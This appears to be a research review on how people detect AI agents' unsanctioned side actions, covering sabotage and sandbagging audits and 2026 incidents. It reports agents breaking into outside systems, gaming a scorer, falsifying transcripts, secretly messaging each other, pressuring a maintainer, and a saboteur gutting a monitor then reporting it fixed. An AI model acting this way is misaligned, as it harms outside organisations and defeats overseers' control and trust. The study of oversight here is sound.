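Suspicion worked much better in an audit at Anthropic. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the checks Anthropic runs before releasing a model would expose one that was trying to harm the company. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training.

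An AI auditing agent tested the five models on simulated tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. It scored the models on various kinds of misconduct and wrote a summary of each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing how the researchers had trained each one.

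He classified all five correctly. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. One saboteur had been asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It removed the patterns the monitor used to detect misconduct, then reported that the service was fixed.

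The auditing agent's scores and reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a summary. For example, if 10 of 1,000 transcripts show blatant sabotage and score 10 for misconduct, while the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, close to a harmless model's. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores.

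The harmless models made the audit harder than usual because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. One of them gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones.

This was an easy case in most other ways, as the researchers acknowledge by using the word "overt" in the paper's title. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. Some of the saboteurs' actions were too destructive to be mistakes, and some of their written reasoning stated outright that they meant to harm Anthropic. One such transcript is nearly enough to prove sabotage. If a model only did slightly worse work than it could, each transcript might look like an honest error, and the auditor would have to compare the model's performance over many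 tasks. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. A model that recognised the audit as a test might also behave well until it was over.

Bowman's task also differed from overseeing an agent at work. He had to judge a model's general behaviour, so he could miss most of its sabotage and still reach the right verdict. The finance manager in the earlier example has to catch one email in one run. The experiment had only one auditor, an expert who was also one of the researchers, so it shows what a well-prepared person can do rather than what most people would.

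### Models built to fool the auditors

A month earlier, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had reported a much harder test. A model *sandbags* when it hides how capable it is, for example by deliberately doing badly in a safety test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and tried to make them hard to tell apart. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

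The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models, so it would have done better by declaring every model harmless. The first team had given harmless models odd habits that didn't affect their test scores, and the second team mistook some of these for signs of sandbagging. The second team then got another 80 person-hours and was allowed to retrain the models, which it couldn't do before. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still got only two of the five right.

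These auditors had 80 times as long as Bowman in the first round alone, so lack of time can't explain most of the difference. They had plenty of evidence but struggled to interpret it. Suspicion may even have hurt them, since people who expect deception can easily read it into any odd behaviour.

The result comes from one team of auditors facing models that other experts had built to defeat them, and Taylor and colleagues say it can't provide a general detection rate. Sandbagging also differs from a side action, because the model underperforms on its assigned task instead of doing something extra. A poor test score may just reflect low ability, whereas an email to an outside address leaves a definite event in a log.

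### Judging whether someone is lying

A suspicious manager might ask the agent what it did, instead of searching the log, and try to judge whether the answer is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports on how well people judge whether other people are lying. The 24,483 judges heard, watched or read statements and decided whether each was a lie. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements, and their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, about a third of the code auditors'. People with relevant jobs, such as police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than others who judged the same statements.

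Everyone in these experiments knew that some statements might be lies. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without such a prompt, people believe what they hear and catch almost no lies. His example is psychology experiments in which a researcher's assistant poses as another participant and the real participants hardly ever suspect it.

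By this account, asking people to consider whether a statement is a lie raises the share of lies they catch from nearly zero to about half. Levine reports that making them more suspicious after that does little for their overall accuracy, because they catch more lies but also disbelieve roughly as many more true statements. For example, with a d′ of 0.24, someone who becomes suspicious enough to catch 70% of lies will believe only about 39% of true statements. If half of the statements are lies, this person is right about 54% of the time, the same as before.

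People seem to do no better when the speaker is an AI model. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) describe a game they ran for three days at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two chatbots about an incident such as a stolen password, knowing that one was allowed to lie and the other was instructed to tell the truth. They could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off. They chose the one allowed to lie in 235 of 415 games (56.6%). For a choice between two, this also corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24.

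Players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Those who accused a chatbot directly were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't, though that gap could be chance. A simple statistical model based only on style, such as how often a chatbot hedged or answered with a question, identified the liar in about 76% of games. The players could have noticed the same signs, but they mostly paid attention to what the chatbots claimed. The researchers fitted the statistical model to these same chatbots, so the signs it used might not work on others. Both chatbots also ran on GPT-4.1, an older model.

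### Why an agent's log is different

There are good reasons not to apply the 54% to someone who reads an agent's records. The agent's lack of a face or voice matters less than it seems, though, because Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who read a transcript and people who could also see and hear the speaker.

A stronger objection is that the judges had nothing to check the statements against. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger, and the judges had to decide immediately. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge this limitation and cite research in which people described how they had discovered real lies. The discovery often took days or longer and involved physical evidence or other people, rarely the liar's behaviour at the time. Levine agrees that people do much better when they can check facts and use what they already know.

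Knowing the speaker's motives can help even more. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who knew what each speaker stood to gain by lying could tell lies from truths almost perfectly. The researchers designed an incentive that predicted who would lie, so motives outside the experiment will usually be less revealing. An agent's motives may be especially hard to guess, but a manager can at least ask whether a shortcut would have helped it finish the job.

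Many side actions also involve no lie. If the agent reports the email openly, the manager only has to read the report and object.

The 54% is therefore a reasonable warning for a manager who relies on the agent's own account, but it has little bearing on one who opens the log, finds the email and asks the firm's auditors whether they requested the list. One phone call could settle the matter, whereas the code auditors had no equally simple way to tell whether an unusual line was sabotage, a mistake or a sensible choice.

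### How much a warning can add

In the illustrative detection chain from the beginning, the manager had a 15% chance of catching a side action. Suppose suspicion makes the manager look at everything on display and act on every side action they recognise. With the other three steps unchanged, the chance of a catch becomes

0.9 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.378, or about 38%.

The manager would catch two and a half times as many side actions but still miss most of them, because some never appear on the screen and others look harmless. A suspicious manager might also ask for fuller records, which would further improve the chance of catching a side action. But if the side action is as hard to recognise as the altered research code, that chance could be much lower than 38%, even for someone who reads every line.

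The people in these experiments also had good reason to stay suspicious, because two or three of the five models in each audit were guilty and one of the two chatbots in the game was always allowed to lie. A manager who starts reading logs after hearing about another firm's leak may find nothing for months and, like other people searching for rare targets, become more likely to miss one.

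## How have real side actions by AI agents come to light?

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic went back through their own records after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both found other break-ins that they had missed.

All of these incidents happened during training or testing. Most came from tests of hacking ability, in which the assigned task is to break into a practice target. The side actions were actual or attempted break-ins at real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

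### Three warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. But according to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in earlier training runs had been leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages since 12 May. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet.

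Staff had three chances to step in before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but this led to no wider response.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

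On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the store. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, fixed the weakness and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response, although other responders had found the board eight days earlier. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

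It is unclear why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have let the run continue because the agents were supposed to be hacking. Scanning a network is alarming in most office software but looks like normal work in a hacking test, so once the responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, they had an innocent explanation for it. The finance manager who assumes that an outside address belongs to the auditors makes a similar mistake.

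Staff may also have felt pressure to keep the tests running. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The account does not connect this exchange to the decision in June, but people who expect such a reply will want strong evidence before they halt a run.

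### How two companies found the same attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July and kept going until Monday. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face did not know about OpenAI's test. Its staff could see only the signals from their own security tools, which an AI model sorts to separate real threats from routine noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered the intrusion when this system linked several signals, but the link came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later, longer account, says that several tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but nothing raised their priority or connected them. The last recorded action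 came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access and about 58 hours after the agents first extracted internal data.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

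On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials, and OpenAI's staff began to discover what the agents were doing. Responders started shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and one of them solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised from this reply that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part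 of the evidence, and they connected it nine days after the break-in began.

### Where the detection chain broke

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Act: the sighting led to no wider response |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the test and found the message board | Act: on-call staff let the run continue |
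| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over the software store | Recognise: leaders repaired the store without understanding the messages |
| 8 to 13 July | Logs held the agents' actions and written reasoning | Show: no monitor brought them to anyone's attention |
| 19 July | Responders received an alert about credentials | None, but the attack on Hugging Face was over |

In the illustrative chain at the beginning, most missed side actions never reached the manager's screen, but at OpenAI, three of the four failures came after someone had seen a sign of trouble. The illustration also had a single overseer, while at OpenAI one team saw the messages, on-call staff judged an alert, and leaders handled a security incident. What one group knew did not reliably reach the next. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that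 the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test.

OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after an investigation in which it had tuned its monitoring to this kind of behaviour. Braz and colleagues' reviewers similarly did better once they knew what sort of fault to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June someone received one but let the run continue.

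Checking the agents' answers would not have exposed the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so a reviewer who saw only the submitted answers could have counted them as successes.

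The investigators, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Although the investigators already knew about the incident, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

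### The maintainer who said no

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its tests had also targeted real people and organisations. AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

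The testing team had records of what each agent did, but no system monitored the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network used to hide where traffic comes from. The team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run within an hour of the alert.

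The alert was an indirect clue, like the half-second delay that led Andres Freund to the XZ Utils backdoor. The team could tell from it that traffic was unusual, but not what the agent had done. The alert also led them to only one run. They found the other affected runs over the following hours and days by searching all the transcripts with software and having experts read them.

By then, the malicious change had failed. A human maintainer of the project had refused to approve it, even though the agent had invented people to pressure the maintainer. Another member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for dangerous files.

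The maintainer refused the change, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that interrupted their coding work. The maintainer had not asked for the change and lost little by refusing it. The maintainer's assigned task was also to review the proposed code and decide whether it belonged in the project, while for AISI the code was a side action somewhere in 122 long transcripts.

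The maintainer could also stop the harm before it happened, because the change could not enter the project without approval. AISI's staff saw the change only after the agent had submitted it. A maintainer also knows what a project's code is for, while the evaluators had to work out from a transcript what the agent was doing in someone else's software.

AISI gives people much of the credit for preventing harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. One maintainer's refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse such a change, and others might have approved it. The refusal also didn't alert AISI. Even a maintainer who was sure that an AI agent had written the code would have had no obvious way to find out whose agent it was.

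### Looking back through old runs

Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs in total, in which a model had broken into the live systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April, according to Willison (2026) in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

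That is about one run in 23,500. A person spending five minutes on each run would need almost six working years to read them all, so Anthropic used AI agents to search them. The search left out some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the company noticed the omission in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among those transcripts, from January.

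The victims had not reported the activity. According to The State of AI, a news site, Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected it.

In its look-back, OpenAI found that on 18 June an agent had got into an Australian government agency's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Its assigned task was to research public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). This incident is the closest of these to the expense example, because the agent was doing ordinary desk research rather than a hacking exercise. A reader of the finished research would have had little reason to ask how the agent got its figures.

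OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August, about two months after it happened, but did not tell the agency until 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed its warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and that someone read it the next day. The agency told Australia's cybersecurity authority on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The owner of a system can't act on a side action that only the agent's developer knows about, and in this case more than a month passed between OpenAI's discovery and the agency's first request for details.

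### By-products and searches

| Incident | How the responsible organisation found it | Time from the side action |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Security alert, then matching credentials | 9 days |
| Open-source project and others (AISI) | Alert about unusual data transfers | up to 3 days |
| First three break-ins (Anthropic) | Search of old runs | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | Second search of old runs | about 7 months |
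| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Search of old runs | about 2 months |

These discoveries all began with either an alert about a by-product of the side action, such as odd network traffic, or a deliberate search, rather than with someone checking the agent's answer or watching it work. In late May, OpenAI's team came closest to catching the agents through direct observation, but its sighting did not stop them.

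The searches found older cases than the alerts did, partly because they covered months of records. But people needed a reason to start searching. The discovery at OpenAI on 20 July prompted the searches that found all four of Anthropic's incidents and the Australian one, so the five rows are not five independent tests of how well people notice side actions. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had missed the July attack, the other incidents might still be undiscovered.

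The list of known cases is short and incomplete. *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (Moon, 2026) reports that outside researchers have revealed further cases. As with fraud, nobody can count the undetected ones.

These agents also worked under conditions that encouraged them to overstep. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. Some tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, though agents also overstepped in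 other runs where they had what they needed.

Side actions should therefore be much rarer in ordinary use, but reviewers tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Most of the side actions in these tests were attacks on computer systems, which security tools are designed to detect. An agent that emails a customer list from its user's own account may not set off an alert. The developers could search months of old runs only because they had kept detailed records, which a firm that uses an agent for its expenses may not have done.

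## What helps people catch more?

A firm can work on any step of the detection chain: what its systems record, what they show, whether people look, whether they recognise a side action, and whether they act on it. Researchers have tested remedies for most of these steps, but usually with people searching for letters, weapons or tumours rather than overseeing agents.

### Records of effects

An agent's log lists its steps, but an overseer looking for side actions mainly needs to know what those steps changed: which files are different, what data left the company and where money went. The systems the agent uses can record this without relying on the agent's own account. In the expense example, the mail server's log would show an email to an outside address with the customer list attached, even if the agent's summary left it out.

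The raw record of an agent's actions is safer to rely on than the agent's own account, which can be wrong without any intent to deceive. One agent's log, for example, listed three items in a shopping cart that held two. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that auditors compare agents' summaries with the raw record of the agents' actions. A firm that rents its agent may have to negotiate for that record. Passi and Singh advise organisations to require access to the records they would need after an incident.

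A list of effects is also short. In the illustrative detection chain, the manager had a 15% chance of catching a side action. Suppose the list raises the chance that the email appears on the screen from 0.6 to 0.9, and the manager reads it nine times out of ten because it takes only a few seconds. The chance of a catch becomes

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

These inputs are guesses, and the evidence for such lists comes from incidents rather than trials. AISI discovered its agents' side actions after an alert about outgoing data, and then paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had tightened internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that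 allow monitors to catch an agent are weakening, so independent records may matter more in future.

The order of the display may also matter. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that software group an agent's actions by goal instead of by time, and ask the user to step in when the terms of the job change. The customer-list email would then fit under neither "match receipts" nor "correct the ledger". The proposal is untested, and it would work only if the software didn't rely on the agent's own explanation to decide which goal each action served.

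### Breaks and planted cases

People in Mackworth's clock-watching experiment recovered fully after half an hour's rest, so a firm could change the person watching a live feed every 30 minutes, which would take two people per feed. A fixed schedule is probably better than asking overseers to stop when their attention slips, because they may not notice that it has. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues studied how 12 people used AI in everyday life. The participants could describe times when they had checked too little, but often hadn't realised it while it was happening.

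Airports plant fake threats because real ones are rare, a problem that rest doesn't solve. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the image was a test. Many countries require it. Screeners who miss too many planted threats have to retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, by the psychologist Mark Becker and others, tested whether planted cases also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the real searches. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained a target, the share of targets the students found in the real searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

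Eye tracking suggests that the students in that last study caught more because they looked sooner at letters that resembled the target planted most often. They didn't examine more letters, and they were no better at identifying a target once they had looked at it. The false alarm rate alone can't rule out that they only lowered their threshold for reporting a target. False alarms in the related experiments were around 1%, and a threshold low enough to explain the whole gain would have raised them to about 1.8%, a rise that a study of 32 people could easily miss.

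The main weakness of planting targets is that it may not help people find other kinds. In another experiment, Becker's team planted only one of the two targets, and people found no more of the other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues: showing people a water bottle in 44% of searches didn't help them find a rare gun. An overseer who practises on planted file deletions may therefore get no better at noticing emails. Planted cases also have to look real. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, some projected threats look artificial, which could make them less useful.

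The ratio in the letter search was also high. A firm that copied it across 10,000 agent sessions would have to plant more than 3,300 false side actions. A much smaller number might still help, but the experiment doesn't show that.

Even if planted cases did not improve attention, they would give the firm a count of what its overseers miss, which it otherwise lacks. Ten cases are too few to reliably tell a good reviewer from a poor one, because a reviewer who catches half of planted cases on average will catch anywhere from two to eight out of ten about 98% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break, a change of task or more training, and that firms could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge staff for other purposes.

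### Handing the task back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried to reverse automation complacency with the flight simulation described earlier. During the first 40 minutes of the 90-minute simulation, all groups rarely noticed when the automated gauge routine failed. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes before the routine resumed. Afterward, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

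This outcome was about the same whether everyone took a turn or only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. Giving turns only to those people takes less staff time, since people who are still paying attention can carry on with their other work. But the experiment followed people for at most 40 minutes after their turn, so it can't show whether doing a task by hand keeps someone more alert months later.

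The nuclear industry has planned for longer periods. A review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a 2016 visit to NuScale Power, which was designing a highly automated plant where six operators could run 12 reactors. NuScale wanted operators to do some automated tasks by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. It also divided reactor start-up into sequences, and operators would check that each had gone correctly before starting the next.

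An agent's work could have similar checkpoints. Reconciling one month's expenses by hand would also remind the manager which files the job needs.

### Better questions

Braz and colleagues told some code reviewers to look for security problems, and those reviewers showed one of the largest gains in any of these experiments. Asking an agent's overseer "Did it send anything outside the company?" is likely to work better than asking "Did you notice anything wrong?", but somebody has to think of the specific question first.

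One way to reduce these misses is to ask people for the most suspicious item instead of a yes or no. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a study in which people asked to pick the item that most resembled a target no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. However, people given this task pick something every time, including in the vast majority of searches that contain no target. When other researchers added a second stage, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a real target, people again missed more targets when targets were rare.

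The method could still suit a firm with a fixed amount of time to investigate. Each reviewer could name the oddest action in every batch of 50 sessions, and someone else could look into it. The number of false alarms would then depend on the number of batches rather than on how readily each reviewer raises an alarm.

Another approach is to teach people what normal looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes training novices to recognise the harmless objects in luggage so that they could notice threats they had never studied. This suits side actions better than planted cases do, because an overseer can learn what an expense job involves without knowing what else an agent might do. However, an agent may reach the same result in a different way each time, so its normal behaviour is probably harder to learn than the usual contents of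 a suitcase.

### A second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third settles any disagreement. The benefit depends on how far the readers miss different things. If each catches 60% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, or 84%.

Two readers who each catch 60% of problems would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 70% if the second caught a quarter of what the first missed. Laboratory results are closer to the lower figure. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too, although a later study was more favourable to using a second searcher.

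Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better used on planted cases. Their participants searched noisy images for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of the real images. Either two people read every image, or one person did and the time saved went to reading planted images, which raised the apparent rate of targets to 44%. Other participants then reviewed doubtful or flagged images. All participants knew why images had been planted, because a hospital could not reasonably deceive its radiologists.

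People searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before declaring an image clear when there were planted images, and 13.5 seconds when there were none. They probably caught more targets but also raised more false alarms. The same happened in a second experiment, with blurred ovals that looked more like tumours. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in sensitivity over two readers and advised against a clinical trial. The result is more encouraging for a firm with only one reviewer, because one person with planted cases did about as well as two people for the same amount of work. But each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers.

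Two overseers of an agent would be less likely to miss the same things if they had different tasks. One could check the ledger against the receipts while the other read only the list of effects. The second person should not know whether the first has approved the run.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think, such as requiring a doctor to pause and name an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several in decisions made with AI advice, including having people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. These reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than explanations of its advice did.

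However, people liked these designs less, and the designs mostly helped those who enjoy thinking hard (a high "need for cognition"). A firm can't count on all its overseers being like that. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also add to mental load and make people's work worse.

The method fits the problem that Herdağdelen and colleagues found, in which an agent usually stated its position before the analyst had taken one. To catch side actions, people would have to commit to a view of what the agent should do, rather than what it should answer. Before opening the log, the manager could write down that the expense job should touch only the receipts, the card statements and the ledger. Anything else in the log would then need an explanation. Sabri plans a pilot in high-school computer science classes to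 compare this kind of prediction with an ordinary approval prompt and with questions that the agent writes.

### Making it easier to stop

Some overseers notice a problem and let it pass. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant saw that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Other participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, but could only accept or reject.

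Passi and Singh argue that employers should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Without these, the overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not gain from approving the work. By that standard, the finance manager who wants the month's accounts closed should not be the overseer.

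Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets paid more than others. But the frequency of the targets had a stronger effect than the reward.

A firm can also make false alarms less disruptive. For example, it can hold any outgoing email with a large attachment until someone releases it, while the agent continues the rest of the job. A wrong suspicion then delays one message instead of halting the whole run, so under the threshold formula given earlier, weaker evidence justifies an alarm. If the total loss from a false alarm falls to a tenth, the best threshold β falls from 99 to 9.9 for the reviewer who caught 27% of side actions when 1% of sessions contained one. Without getting any better at recognising side actions, that reviewer now catches about 63% of them, while the false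 alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1.5%.

The queue also stops emails by default, so an email that nobody looks at stays in the queue. The NRC review describes a driving simulation in which, when drivers were about to steer into another car, the system either gave an alert, stiffened the steering wheel or took over the steering. Taking over worked best, and the two milder measures were about equally effective. Drivers found all three acceptable but liked the takeover least.

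A default is useful only if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Letting software look first

Software can read every session and pass only a few to a person. By December 2026 it was common for one AI model to monitor another in this way, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Suppose a screening program matches Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands in one test and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in another. If those rates held for whole sessions, 10,000 sessions with ten side actions would produce this:

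| | Passed to a person | Not passed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side action | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| Total | 49 | 9,951 | 10,000 |

The person now has 49 sessions to read, and about 18% of them contain a side action, up from 0.1%. That should weaken the effect of rarity and leave time to investigate each session properly.

The objection is that people then become complacent about the screener instead. Nobody will open the other 9,951 sessions, so nobody will find what the screener misses, and people have less reason to check it if it works well. Someone also has to make sure the screener is running. OpenAI's monitoring software was not running before the Hugging Face attack.

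Reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions is a weak safeguard, because a sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of containing the missed side action. Planting false side actions works better here too. If the firm plants 100 and the screener flags 89, its hit rate for that kind of case is probably between about 81% and 94%. Software doesn't get bored, but it can miss a kind of action its designers never considered, and the firm will find this out only if someone thinks to plant one.

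Screening is still worthwhile despite this objection, because people who read everything themselves miss far more. To address the objection, someone has to be responsible for testing the screener and have time set aside to do it.

### What people have tried with agents

Only the first three results in this table come from people working with AI agents:

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Result |
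|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | Coding agent | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands; people blocked 13.6% |
| Feedback on earlier mistakes | Coding agent | Silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% |
| Clearer display of steps | Web-browsing agent | Accuracy of 77%, compared with 73% |
| Judging first | AI decision aid | Less overreliance |
| Specific instruction | Code review | Exposed password found by 46%, compared with 3% |
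| Planted cases | Letter search | Hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% |
| Second reader | Search for letters and ovals | About as good as one reader with planted cases |
| Handing the task back | Flight simulation | More automation failures detected |
| Half-hour breaks | Clock-watching | Full recovery |
| Automatic override | Driving simulation | Better than warnings |

Of the remedies in this section, researchers have tested only screening against something close to a side action. The feedback and display trials used faulty work instead. Practice may also explain part of the gain from feedback.

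Most of the other remedies address weaknesses in human attention that probably don't depend on what a person is watching, so at least some of them would likely help people oversee agents too. How much they would help is less certain, because side actions vary, unlike a target such as the letter T, which looks the same every time.

### Does the work wear down the overseer?

Most of these remedies assume the overseer's ability is fixed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents weakens that ability.

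Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents more than the people who use them. They argue that a user who has a job to finish soon finds it tedious to approve the agent's steps as well, and tired people approve without reading. The user also gets less practice at the work, like the industrial plant operators Bainbridge described. Developers may then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the next agent on them. That agent would learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make its overseers even less careful.

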